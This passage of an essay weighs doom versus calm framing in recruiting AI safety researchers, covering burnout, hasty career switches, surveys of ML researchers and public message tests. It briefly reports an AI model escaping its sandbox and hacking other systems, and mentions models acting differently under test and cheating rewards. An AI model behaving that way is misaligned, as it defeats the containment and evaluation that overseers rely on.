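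Distance from the field can also cause problems. Therapists told Rodriguez that some clients feel cut off because friends and relatives think they are alarmist or have joined a cult. One participant in the August discussion found it harder to think about AI safety outside the Bay Area, in places where few people understood the worry. So the prediction that people with friends outside the field cope better may hold only if those friends are sympathetic.

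Lo and colleagues found that postdocs who felt more control over the boundary between work and private life were more satisfied with their work-life balance, and that those with better balance had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression. This fits the idea that being unable to switch off from work harms people. But the researchers surveyed everyone only once, and depression may also make people feel that their lives are out of balance, however many hours they work.

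### Data that would separate recruitment from the work

To distinguish anxious recruits from a stressful job, researchers would need to measure distress before people enter the field, then follow both those who get in and those who don't. This example uses invented numbers for the share of people with high anxiety:

| | If anxious people are recruited | If the work causes anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Similar young researchers in other fields | 15% | 15% |
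| All applicants, before selection | 30% | 15% |
| Accepted applicants, a year later | 30% | 30% |
| Rejected applicants, a year later | 30% | 15% |

A survey of current workers covers only the third row, where the two explanations predict the same result. MATS could easily collect data for the other rows, since it turned down about 2,000 applicants for summer 2026. Applicants would need to know that their answers couldn't affect their chances of admission, or they would have good reason to say they were calm even if they weren't.

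Rejected applicants aren't a perfect comparison, because rejection can itself cause anxiety. Suppose 30% of AI safety workers have anxiety, and rejection raises the rate among rejected applicants from 15% to 20%. The work would then appear to add 10 percentage points when it really added 15. Following the applicants for longer would help, since many will have settled into other jobs.

The timing of the first measurement also matters. People waiting for a decision may be unusually tense, and people who have just discovered the field may be enjoying the kind of high that Rodriguez remembered. An introductory course would be a better place to take the first measurement than a fellowship application. A questionnaire there could ask how people usually feel as well as how they have felt in the past two weeks, which would help distinguish an anxious temperament from temporary distress.

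Later questionnaires could record what kind of contract people have, how likely they think their work is to succeed, and how many of their friends are colleagues. If someone's distress drops soon after they get a permanent job while their estimate of the risk from AI stays the same, job insecurity is the more likely cause. Researchers would also have to keep contacting people who leave, because many of those who burned out may be among them.

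## When a fast career switch is a mistake

Doom framing gives people a reason to hurry as well as to care. Someone who expects AI to take over within three years may leave a degree or a job within weeks, before learning whether the new work suits them. Some of these switches go well and others badly, but nobody appears to have published how often either happens. The evidence is a handful of stories, and people whose switch was unremarkable have little reason to write about it.

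### People who left quickly

Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. She told Forbes she feared she might not live to graduate. Landymore retold her story in 2025 in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*. Fear may not have been her only reason for leaving, since she had hoped to meet other students interested in making AI safe and was apparently disappointed. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to go back.

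*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes another quick switch, by a software engineer who believed in 2023 that every job in AI safety was extremely competitive and that they would need several years to build skills and connections. They found a policy job three months after leaving software engineering. They warn that their story might not apply to anyone else, and the field has become more crowded since.

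Examples of fast switches that failed are harder to find. A university organiser who took part in the Generator Residency at Constellation in the summer of 2026 saw a fair amount of burnout there. Constellation is a workspace in the San Francisco Bay Area used by people from many of the main AI safety organisations. One resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. That person burned out quickly, moved back towards a conventional career, and gave up some of the AI safety work they had been doing before the residency.

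Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. The resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life, and in the Bay Area the subject came up at the office, at lunch, in a shared house and at parties. The organiser suspects that management was a problem for others. Several residents found senior colleagues unclear about what they wanted and unreliable on anything that wasn't urgent. So a switch can fail because the job is badly managed, even if the person chose it carefully. The organiser also wonders whether other high-pressure fields have much the same problems.

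The most painful account is an answer to a local effective altruism group's survey, and someone posted it under an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about therapy. The respondent had been happy working with children. In 2020 they joined a reading group and a fellowship, read a great deal, and became convinced by argument that they were needed in a more important career. They left their job and were unproductive and unhappy for years, but kept going partly because others around them were also suffering and still working. When they tried to return to their old career, they could no longer do it as well, and the family support they had counted on fell through. Asked to put a value on their involvement, they wrote minus $100,000.

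This person doesn't say which cause they worked on, so the story is about effective altruism in general rather than AI safety. They mention being persuaded by careers advice and rough estimates of how much good they could do, not by predictions of doom. But they describe using these arguments to overrule clear evidence that the change was bad for them, and a warning of extinction would work at least as well for that purpose.

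They also asked how the survey would count them. They had changed their career plans, which many programmes treat as a success. The organiser at Constellation similarly complains about programmes that record placements but rarely check on people six months later. Until programmes also count departures, their records will make fast switches look better than they are.

Alarm can also push people out of university without bringing them into AI safety. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a LessWrong discussion, a 19-year-old mathematics student who had read *AI 2027* expected AGI to be doing their intended job by the time they graduated. The student was considering learning a trade and spending the next few years travelling and partying. Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI advised against dropping out. They didn't regret their own decision, but they already had a bachelor's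 degree and hadn't left to improve their life. They suggested taking a break or changing subject instead, and worried that students who dropped out over one forecast and later regretted it would make the community look like a cult.

### The appeal of special knowledge

People may be drawn to a sudden career change partly for reasons that have little to do with fear. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Greenberg said that people find it "incredibly attractive" to feel they have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. He thinks the same attraction exists in many other areas. The knowledge can also give life meaning and connect a person to others who share it.

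Greenberg offered this as an observation, not a finding. It has no bearing on whether the knowledge is correct, since people can enjoy knowing something important that is true. But it does complicate the critics' prediction about recruits who seek urgency for its own sake. A recruit may instead be drawn by the sense of being one of the few who understand, and a slow emergency would then attract them nearly as much as a fast one.

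If the early high that Rodriguez described is as common as therapists told her, the first weeks after someone becomes convinced are a bad time to give up anything they can't get back, because they feel sure about the work but know very little about what it is like.

### How urgency can crowd out curiosity

Someone who switches careers quickly may stay in the field but do worse research than they could have done. A popular LessWrong essay makes this argument, starting from conversations its author often has with newcomers. In an imagined example, a newcomer is studying machine learning because it seems necessary for alignment. When asked what they have found fun lately, they describe a video of an octopus making a strange swirling movement, which they suggest might be meant to frighten predators. They are fascinated by animal behaviour, but stopped thinking about it when they started trying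 to learn machine learning.

The essay distinguishes three ways of thinking. In what the author calls urgent fake thinking, a person goes through the motions of thinking, for example by answering rehearsed questions with rehearsed answers from a blog post. They don't notice contradictions, look for new hypotheses or make predictions that could turn out wrong. Someone doing urgent real thinking starts from how they want the world to go and works out what would get it there, including what science they would have to do. In playful thinking, a person follows a question only because it interests them, as the newcomer did with the octopus.

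The author thinks urgency damages research in two ways. It tempts people into fake thinking, because repeating the field's arguments feels like progress. Even when the thinking is real, people learn to drop any idea whose use they can't explain, and after cutting off enough of these ideas, they stop having them. The author compares this to knocking over a toddler's tower whenever it gets three blocks high.

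Giving up time to play with ideas would be a serious loss in a young field, where researchers must decide which problems are worth working on. Someone who studies only what others recommend gets little practice at that and ends up with the same ideas as everybody else. Playing with an idea helps a person understand it well enough to recognise where else it applies.

Several readers recognised the problem. One said they immediately checked every new idea against their goal and rejected almost all of them. Another pointed out that even very good research ideas look unpromising at first, and that a person obsessed with impact can't bear to spend days on something that may have none. An alignment researcher wrote that most of what made them useful came from about six months of following their own interests, right after they had decided to devote their life to the alignment problem. This last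 case complicates a simple version of the argument, because the researcher was still able to play just after becoming convinced of the stakes.

Two other readers were less persuaded. They noticed that the author's examples of fun were mostly mathematics and physics, which clever people already admire. One of them had spent childhood riding bicycles without ever wondering how the gears worked. The newcomer in the essay objects that play sounds inefficient when experts have already listed what to learn. The author replies that people need to play with the material even to learn a set list quickly, because they remember and use ideas better after exploring them for no particular reason.

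The essay calls intensity an appropriate response to existential risk, and its author later said that some people are well suited to urgent, focused work and should have more room for it. The harm comes when others copy that intensity. Advice to keep up other interests doesn't help much if people in the field get excited only when a newcomer describes a plan to save the world.

None of this is based on measurement, and readers who liked the essay had more reason to reply. It also probably applies to some jobs more than others. A junior engineer running experiments for someone else's project needs less of a taste for choosing questions than the project's leader does. But if the essay is right, doom framing could reduce curiosity even if it deters no curious applicants.

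### The case for speed

The obvious objection to a slower switch is that it may take too long. In *How do I plan my life*, a computer science student due to graduate in 2028 worked out that a doctorate would come in 2031 at the earliest. Prediction markets at the time gave AGI close to an even chance of arriving before 2028. Nikola Jurković, who had been active in Harvard's student AI safety club, told Forbes in 2025 that if AI will automate a person's career by the end of the decade, each year at college leaves less time for an already short career. But the AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely.

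The forecasts had become more alarming by May 2026, when Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed careers with Zershaaneh Qureshi. Jack Clark of Anthropic had given a 60% chance that AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, and forecasters Todd trusted gave about a 10% chance that this would begin in 2026. Todd thinks each leading company could then deploy the equivalent of about ten million researchers and make perhaps five years of progress in one year. People still training at that point might have missed their chance to influence what happened.

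Todd nonetheless thinks not everyone should plan around the shortest AGI timeline. He describes three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and advises people to weigh urgency against their career stage. A senior government official can do a lot this year, but a new graduate can't and has more to gain from scenarios that leave time to become good at something.

He also thinks many people can move into the field within months because they already have skills it needs. Organisations told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people who can manage staff, keep accounts, run offices, write and explain. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says strong software engineers could apply immediately for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. It describes a doctorate from a top-ten machine-learning department as a route to leading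 research.

Switching quickly is much less risky for people with an established profession than for a first-year student. An accountant who joins a safety organisation can still work as an accountant, and could leave with more experience on their CV. An 80,000 Hours adviser thinks people from many backgrounds can make the move in three months, but says some will first need about a year in an ordinary job to build relevant skills. Another writer on careers in the field thinks it is better to stay out of AI work while improving than to rush into a job that fits badly.

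### A worked comparison

The disagreement about how fast to switch depends on how long useful work will remain possible and how likely people are to stay. An example with invented rates shows how the two interact. Suppose useful work remains possible for another five years. One person switches now and has a 30% chance of leaving at the end of each year. Another trains for two years, then starts work with a 5% chance of leaving at the end of each year.

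The first person works the whole of the first year, has a 70% chance of still being there in the second, a 49% chance in the third, and so on. Their expected years of work are

1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 ≈ 2.8

The second person has only three years left after training, but will probably work all of them:

1 + 0.95 + 0.90 ≈ 2.9

So the two plans are nearly equal over five years. They are far from equal over three years or ten. The last column also supposes that training makes each year of work worth one and a half times as much:

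| Years in which work is useful | Switch now | Train for two years first | Train first, with the gain in skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

If three years remain, training is worthwhile only if it makes each year of work more than twice as valuable. With ten years, the fast switcher gains little from the extra time because they will almost certainly have quit before the end. At a 30% yearly rate of leaving, they can expect at most about 3.3 years of work, however long the world lasts.

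People also learn on the job. If the fast switcher becomes as productive as the trained person after two years of work, the switcher's five-year total rises from 2.8 to 3.3, still below the trained person's 4.3.

The result depends most on the rates of leaving. If the fast switcher had the same 5% chance of leaving each year as the trained person, they would work an expected 4.5 years out of five. Switching immediately would then be much better unless training greatly improved their work. Ignoring any gain in skill, the fast switcher is expected to do more work over five years if their yearly chance of leaving is below about 28%, and over ten years if it is below about 9%.

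Nobody knows the real rates. Any difference between trained and untrained workers could be a selection effect, since patient people may be more likely both to train and to stay. Training also has risks, since a person may lose interest or fail to find a job afterwards. If the trained person had only an 80% chance of reaching the field, their five-year total would fall from 2.9 to 2.3. But someone who learns during a course that they dislike the work loses less than someone who learns it after quitting their job.

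A person who is unsure how much time is left can average over the possibilities. If they give three years a 50% chance, five years 30%, and ten years 20%, switching now gives about 2.6 expected years of work and training first gives about 2.7. Training first comes out ahead even though three years is the most likely outcome, because the choice makes a much bigger difference in the ten-year scenario. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* similarly warns against relying on the median forecast, and argues that how well a particular doctorate suits the person usually matters more.

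A good argument for switching quickly is that a year of work may be worth more if little time is left, because few others will be ready. If each year counts double in the three-year case, switching now scores 3.7 and training first scores 3.2. A doctorate would also delay the switch by more than the two years in the example, although a student who can study AI safety during it doesn't have to wait.

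### Questions to settle before switching

A person considering a fast switch should estimate how long useful work will be possible and how uncertain they are, because a single date isn't enough to decide on. If they would regret the switch in every case where that period lasts more than four years, they should be confident that it will be shorter before switching.

A fast career switch can be a mistake when there is no real job that uses something the person is already good at. Todd suggests asking people at the prospective employer how one's skills might help, and what to do over the next three months to become the best candidate. Asking or applying before resigning takes little effort. The organiser at Constellation worries particularly about people in mid-career, who may give up status, friends and a city they like for a field that has no suitable place for them.

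A weekend project or a part-time course will give someone considering a switch some idea of whether they like the work itself. A person who is bored by a small experiment on a language model probably won't enjoy several years of such experiments, however much they care about the outcome. The respondent who regretted leaving their old career wished that people had encouraged them to try a project alongside it first.

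Whether a fast switch is wise depends partly on how the person handles pressure. Someone who already can't stop thinking about work should expect that to get worse among people who talk about AI at dinner. An old friend or a partner may judge how they handle pressure better than they can, even without sharing their views on AI.

Whether a fast switch is a mistake depends partly on whether the person can go back. Students often can. Harvard College's *Leaves of Absence* reports that about 235 of its students take leave each year on average, for all sorts of reasons. They can pause indefinitely and still return to finish the degree. Employees may be able to arrange unpaid leave or fewer hours. Anyone relying on savings, relatives or an old employer should check before leaving that the money will last and the offer is firm, because the person who would have paid to undo their switch lost both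 of the ways back they had planned.

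## Whether calmer technical framings recruit stronger researchers

Critics of doom framing worry less about people who switch careers too fast than about those who don't respond to the message at all, especially machine-learning researchers with good jobs. They expect a calmer, more technical message to reach them. A few studies asked such researchers what they liked to read about AI safety and what would interest them in working on it. Their answers are indirect evidence about recruitment, since none of the studies recorded who later applied for a job.

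### What researchers liked to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, ran a small pilot study. They picked authors at random from three leading machine-learning conferences and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety, some written and some recorded as talks. About 28 people went through all eight. They rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. Combining the three ratings gave this order of preference:

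| Place | Author | Subject of the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Ways of thinking about future AI systems |
| 2 | Vael Gates | What AI researchers think of the arguments about risk |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | Common misconceptions about alignment |
| 5 | Stuart Russell | A short overview of the concern |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | The main directions of alignment research |
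| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | How deep learning could produce dangerously misaligned models |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | A longer argument that advanced AI is an existential risk |

Researchers' average liking scores were 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, where 4 was neutral. A reader calculated that a gap this size would appear by chance about 29% of the time if researchers liked the two equally. That calculation treated the scores as coming from separate groups, but the same people rated both, so a paired test might give stronger or weaker evidence of a difference. Gates and Burns didn't run a statistical test, and with 28 people, only the difference between the top and bottom of the list deserves much trust.

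In written comments, researchers commonly said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and a focus on existential risk or fears. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical primers and more lists of problems that machine-learning researchers could start on immediately. The introductions by Christiano, Cotra and Carlsmith came last, though Gates and Burns noted that people in effective altruism tend to like them.

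The ranking is weaker evidence for technical framing than it looks, because it doesn't follow the division between doom and technical framing very closely. Gates's talk, on the arguments for AI risk, came second. Christiano's overview of research directions, the closest of the eight to technical framing, came sixth. Carlsmith's talk came last, though it is careful philosophy with little alarm in its tone. None of the eight resembles Coxon's resignation post. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers dislike philosophical argument than that they dislike alarm.

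Prestige may have affected the ratings too, because participants could see who wrote each piece. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were established AI researchers, while Cotra and Carlsmith were not. An argument may seem less speculative when it comes from someone whose papers you cite than from a stranger. But prestige can't explain the whole order. Christiano had helped invent one of the most widely used training methods in the field and still came sixth, while Gates isn't an AI researcher.

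Steinhardt's posts were also easier to like than Carlsmith's talk. One reader pointed out that several of the best-liked pieces argue less forcefully for existential risk, and that people tend to like and agree with material that doesn't challenge them. The researchers might have liked an excellent essay on another machine learning topic more than all eight. They weren't asked whether they had changed their minds or now wanted to work on the problem.

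### What researchers said they would need

In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 97 researchers in person for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all had submitted papers to a major machine-learning conference. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that these systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down.

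*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) reports that 82 of the 86 people contacted five to six months after their interviews replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new at work. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of this came from the arguments and how much from spending an hour with a well-informed and attentive listener.

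Fewer researchers were interested in doing the work themselves. Gates asked 55 of them whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were interested and three were already doing it. The true level of interest was probably lower, since Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

Those who were interested mostly said they would need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Gates suspects that many of them thought they were being asked whether they had room for a project close to their current research. Gates advises recruiters to offer concrete problems related to what a researcher already does, rather than general philosophical ideas. This supports technical framing more directly than the reading study does, because it concerns what people would work on. However, Gates was thinking of researchers who might add an alignment project to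 their existing work, and someone who has to leave a job may need a different kind of reason.

Another of Gates's findings supports the case for doom framing. Researchers who didn't expect AGI at all were rarely concerned about the risk, and those who expected it sooner were more interested in doing alignment research. A message that makes AGI seem near might therefore increase interest. But the link could also arise because people who find AGI fascinating both expect it soon and want to study it.

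The interviews also provide a rough check on whether the arguments put off the strongest researchers. Interviewees who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37) and had a higher average h-index, the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each. So the claim that AI could be dangerous doesn't seem to have repelled the most accomplished people in this group. However, Gates examined many relationships without adjusting for their number, so some would look strong by chance.

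A researcher's h-index made no difference to whether they would work on alignment, and agreeing with the arguments that AI is risky made surprisingly little difference. Convincing researchers of the risk and interesting them in the research seem to be largely separate tasks, so an advertisement could succeed at one and fail at the other.

### How well the early evidence has aged

When Gates conducted the interviews, months before ChatGPT appeared, 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. In Field's survey, published in 2025, about two-thirds of experts knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The samples and questions differ, but a recruiter today is less likely to be the first to explain the idea to a researcher.

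Some of the researchers Gates interviewed said they would need to see examples of the problem in existing systems before taking an interest. Recruiters can now point to some. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) mentions an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked other systems. An engineer who dismissed warnings as speculation in 2022 may find such an incident harder to dismiss. Recruiters can also use it to describe the danger in a way that is both alarming and technical.

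In Field's more recent reading experiment, experts found a passage by Russell most convincing. It came from the essay that placed fifth in 2022, so a text's ranking depends on what researchers are comparing it with. Nobody appears to have repeated either study with a question about applying for work.

### Fear, hope and the general public

Larger experiments have tested alarming messages on the American public. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI or no article. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe because people misused it or it escaped control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

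The fear article raised people's estimate of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a scale from 1 to 7, 9% of people who read the fear article called the risk extremely high, compared with 2% of those who read no article. The fear article was less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

Support for regulating AI rose after all three articles and was highest among people who had read the hope article, apparently because it was more credible and made regulation seem more likely to work. But the differences between the three articles weren't statistically significant, so the result doesn't establish that hope wins more support for regulation than fear does. Fear did the most to increase support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

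The measure closest to recruitment was whether people intended to read more about the risks and talk to others about them. The fear and hope articles both raised these intentions a little. People who felt strong fear or hope were more likely to say they would follow up. Johanna cautions that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

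A test of campaign messages was less favourable to warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

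Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. That exception is relevant because fellowships recruit many people of about that age, but the group probably contained little more than a hundred people.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. Their survey didn't test these explanations. It also only measured how messages compare with one another, so it doesn't show that people dislike extinction messages in absolute terms.

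Engagious, which runs focus groups, held dial tests in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions by turning a dial as they listened. The most effective story began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to emerging ones such as the model that escaped its sandbox, and ended with future catastrophe. So a warning of catastrophe may work better after people have heard about something that has already happened. But the story was meant to build support for safety rules among people, most of whom will never work on AI.

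### Why popularity is a poor guide to recruitment

These tests of the public recorded opinions, intentions and preferences, not recruitment. The strongest action Trippenbach and colleagues considered was a petition or a letter, a much smaller commitment than entering AI safety work, which may mean giving up a salary. Very few members of a representative sample could do the research, either.

Another difference is that a campaigner needs a message that moves a great many people a little, while a recruiter can ignore almost everybody if the message strongly affects a few of the right people.

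Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of people always choose an extinction message as the most compelling and 50% always choose it as the least. The message would rank near the bottom of a test like the one in 2025. But if one in a thousand of the people who found it most compelling later became a safety researcher, it would recruit 100 researchers for every million people who saw it. A popular message about jobs might recruit none. The 2025 results are equally compatible with this scenario and with one in which the extinction message recruits nobody.

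Trippenbach and colleagues similarly suggest in a footnote that members of the AI safety community are unusual, because early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act while most people turn away from such warnings. If so, doom framing helped select the people now in the field, and they may overestimate how well it works on everybody else. But the footnote contains no data on how people entered the field.

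### What a calm message could gain

The best argument for calm framing is that technically trained people find it more credible. The complaints that Gates and Burns collected are some evidence for this, as is the lower credibility of Johanna's fear article, though its readers were ordinary Americans. A researcher who spots one exaggerated claim in an advertisement may stop trusting the rest of it. But this is more a reason to be accurate than to be calm, since an accurate message can still be alarming.

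Calm framing can also give curious people a specific problem to think about. A description of a model that behaves differently when it suspects a test raises questions such as how anyone could detect this. A warning that everybody may die also raises questions, but an engineer can't start work on most of them right away. If urgency tends to crowd out curiosity, a calm introduction might also help people do better research after they join.

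The third advantage is a wider pool of candidates. In Field's survey, 77% of experts thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people overstate those risks. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have held both views. A technical advertisement offers these people work they already consider worthwhile, without the doom framing that would make their future colleagues seem to be exaggerating.

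Nobody has counted how many such people would apply. Most of them already have their own research, and agreeing that researchers should be concerned about a problem doesn't mean they want to work on it.

### Whether interesting puzzles lead people to less important work

The main objection to calm framing is that people drawn by interesting technical problems may work on whichever problems they like best. In 2022, a reader of Gates and Burns's results suggested that gentler introductions could persuade more researchers but leave them working on topics less relevant to existential safety. Another reader guessed that a typical researcher would enjoy Steinhardt's posts and carry on with their career as before.

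If researchers want problems close to their existing work, as Gates's interviews suggest, recruiters who offer such problems will end up with a field shaped by what machine-learning researchers already do. Only some of that work will be useful for controlling much more powerful systems.

*PSA*, a LessWrong post of June 2026, seems to describe such a field. Its original title said that almost nobody was working on alignment. Its two writers, who work on AI safety but not on alignment, had met someone who assumed that much of the community was trying to work out how to align superintelligent AI. The exceptions they knew of were the Alignment Research Center, a new organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered individuals. They wrote that most other people did less direct work, such as testing what models can do, assessing risks, designing controls and writing policy.

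The writers later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to refer to people "directly working on superintelligent alignment". They took no position on whether the situation was bad. They also said they weren't sure where to draw the line, since many people work on aligning current models in the hope that those models will help align later ones.

The most substantial reply to *PSA*, apparently from Christiano, gave an estimate of "a few hundred people" doing direct alignment work. He included people researching how to supervise capable systems, how training generalises, and what happens inside models. He agreed that too few people work on methods that would work at any level of capability, but thought it was a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. A little over a thousand people worked full time in the field in 2025, so a few hundred would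 be a substantial minority.

The disagreement is mostly about what counts as relevant. One participant thought that aligning a superintelligence would be so different from aligning current models that lessons from one would be of little use for the other. Christiano and several others expected many of the lessons to carry over. A recruiter who wants people to work on "what matters most" has to take a side before judging whether a message has succeeded.

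Even if the field does neglect the central problem, framing is only one possible cause. People who discussed the post suggested several others:

- The central problem is very hard, and it isn't obvious how abstract theory applies to large language models, so people choose problems on which they can make progress.
- The largest AI companies share less than they used to, and outsiders often can't train or even study the most powerful models.
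- Funding may be easier to get for smaller and more tractable problems.
- Many researchers have deliberately bet on aligning the first slightly superhuman systems and using those to align the next.

Status could also play a part. The 2024 essay *A rocket interpretability analogy* argues that people copy those who appear to be doing well. Researchers who study the inside of models have money, confidence and a growing group of colleagues, while those who rely on philosophy and mathematics admit that they don't know what they're doing. A newcomer could be drawn to the first group whatever message brought them into the field.

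Screening and the jobs on offer also matter. Fellows must choose from projects that mentors propose, and employees work on what their employer needs. Someone drawn to the field by a warning about superintelligence may spend two years building tests for current models because that was the job available.

Doom framing can also lead people away from alignment research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the organisations most closely associated with warnings of extinction, has a very small alignment team. According to a statement by Rob Bensinger quoted under the post, the institute mainly tries to ensure there is enough time to solve the problem. That is a reasonable choice for people who think research is unlikely to succeed in time, but a more frightening advertisement might therefore produce more campaigners and no more alignment researchers.

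The history doesn't fit the objection very well either. Public messages have become more alarming over the past few years, while the field has moved towards work on current models. If calm framing were the main cause of that move, we would expect the messages to have become calmer. But recruitment advertisements may have changed differently from public warnings, and nobody seems to have tracked them.

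One participant suggested that selection had once worked in the opposite direction. Early researchers put their hopes in theory that no one could yet test, an approach with a poor record in the history of science. People who knew that record may have stayed away. On this account, an abstract and urgent message kept out the practical researchers the field later needed.

A proper test of the objection would take people with similar skills and job options who entered the field through different messages, and compare what they work on several years later. The June post has no data on how anyone entered. It is weak evidence that the field neglects its central problem, and hardly any evidence that calm framing is the cause.

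### Whether leaving out the danger is honest

Some defenders of doom framing would object to a softer message even if it recruited better people. If an organisation's leaders believe AI will probably kill everyone, but its advertisement mentions only interesting machine learning problems, applicants may get a false idea of the job.

No advertisement can include everything an organisation believes, so the objection is strong mainly when the missing information would change the applicant's decision. An engineer might take a job evaluating models, then discover that the organisation plans to abandon research and campaign for a ban if the next model looks dangerous. Another might find that colleagues discuss their chances of survival over lunch every day. Both could fairly complain that they should have heard about this before they left their old jobs.

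People also argued about this when they discussed the reading study in 2022. One was alarmed by the idea of choosing arguments for how well they persuade, because this works equally well for false claims. Another replied that starting from ideas a person already accepts was fine as long as everything said was true, and that they would be happy for people who dismiss the risk to do the same.

The second view seems right about an introductory talk, where the listener has time to hear the rest and loses little by leaving. But before an organisation offers someone a job, it should have told them what its leaders think about the risk and how that affects its plans, whatever the first advertisement emphasised.

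Doom framing can also be dishonest. Many organisations employ people who disagree widely about the danger, and some safety researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely. If such a team predicted extinction in its job adverts because that drew more applicants, it would misrepresent its own beliefs by overstating the danger.

### Whether a calm message is enough to make someone leave a good job

A well-paid engineer who finds alignment fascinating can read about it in their spare time and keep their current job. Defenders of doom framing can argue that people give up good jobs only when they feel that something important depends on it, and that a list of research problems won't produce that feeling.

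Gates's follow-up gives this a little support. None of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest in alignment reported doing anything new at work five to six months later. But the overall rate was only 15%, so we would expect about two of the 13 to have acted, and a result of zero could easily be chance. The 12 people who did act had not expressed any interest, which suggests the question measured motivation poorly.

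Johanna's results suggest that people don't need to be frightened to take an interest, because hope also raised their intention to follow up. But an intention to read an article is weak evidence of whether someone would leave a job. People might also leave for better pay, better colleagues or more interesting work, and the large AI companies can offer all of these. Alarm is probably most useful to an organisation that can't compete on pay or prestige, but that organisation would have to accept the risk that some recruits leave their jobs in a hurry and regret it.

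### A calmer case from a safety leader

Rohin Shah's career shows that someone can be committed to AI safety without expecting doom. Shah heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and has worked on the subject since 2017. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, reproduced in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says it is plausible that an AI system will develop goals that lead to catastrophe, but that he has seen no compelling argument that this "happens by default". He thinks the possibility is enough to justify a large effort to prevent it.

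One of Shah's reasons concerns how companies train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for doing well on a task, and the system may learn to cheat. But the tasks last a week or a month at most, so Shah expects the system to learn to get whatever reward is available within that time. Taking over the world would serve a goal that extends much further into the future. He accepts that a system trained to deceive people on short tasks might go on to deceive them on long ones, but he doesn't expect this.

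He also expects many of the problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, because he originally worried about systems too capable for people to supervise, and he didn't think these existed yet.

A small probability can justify a career if the stakes are large enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of human extinction is 5% and a research team could reduce it to 4.95%. On average, that would save four million of the eight billion people alive. An engineer can accept this reasoning and still believe that things will probably turn out well.

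Shah holds a minority view. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, wrote that most people in AI safety expect AI systems to end up with catastrophically wrong goals unless there is a massive effort to prevent it. One reader thought Shah's own premises should have made him more pessimistic, because if current models are so limited, their good behaviour reveals little about their successors. Another replied that Shah plans for problems expected within about three months to five years and would consider slowing down or pausing if his team wasn't ready for them. The interview dates from December 2025, almost a year before Christiano's much gloomier lectures.

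When asked to make the case for working at Google DeepMind, Shah said that company safety teams probably have the most influence on what is done technically to make AI safe. This pitch appeals to people's wish to be useful, not to fear or an interest in puzzles. It resembles the message that seemed to work among social workers in England.

Shah's hiring needs complicate the idea that recruiters should look for curiosity. His team has plenty of ideas but finds it harder to put them into practice, because a change that makes a model safer may make it slower or worse at something else. Over the past year or two, the team has come to need people who "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who want to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He still values research judgement but gives software engineering more weight than he used to.

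A message about fascinating open problems could therefore attract the wrong people for this team, even if they were brilliant, because they might prefer an elegant method to a simple one that works. A technical message can instead describe the engineering plainly, including the tedious parts, to attract people who enjoy finishing things.

Shah also said that a flood of applications written with AI had made his team less inclined to advertise openly. A message that brings in twice as many applicants may be a nuisance to such an employer. A precise description of the work would be more useful than a general warning about extinction, because only the description can help unsuitable people rule themselves out.

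### Stating the risk and then describing the work

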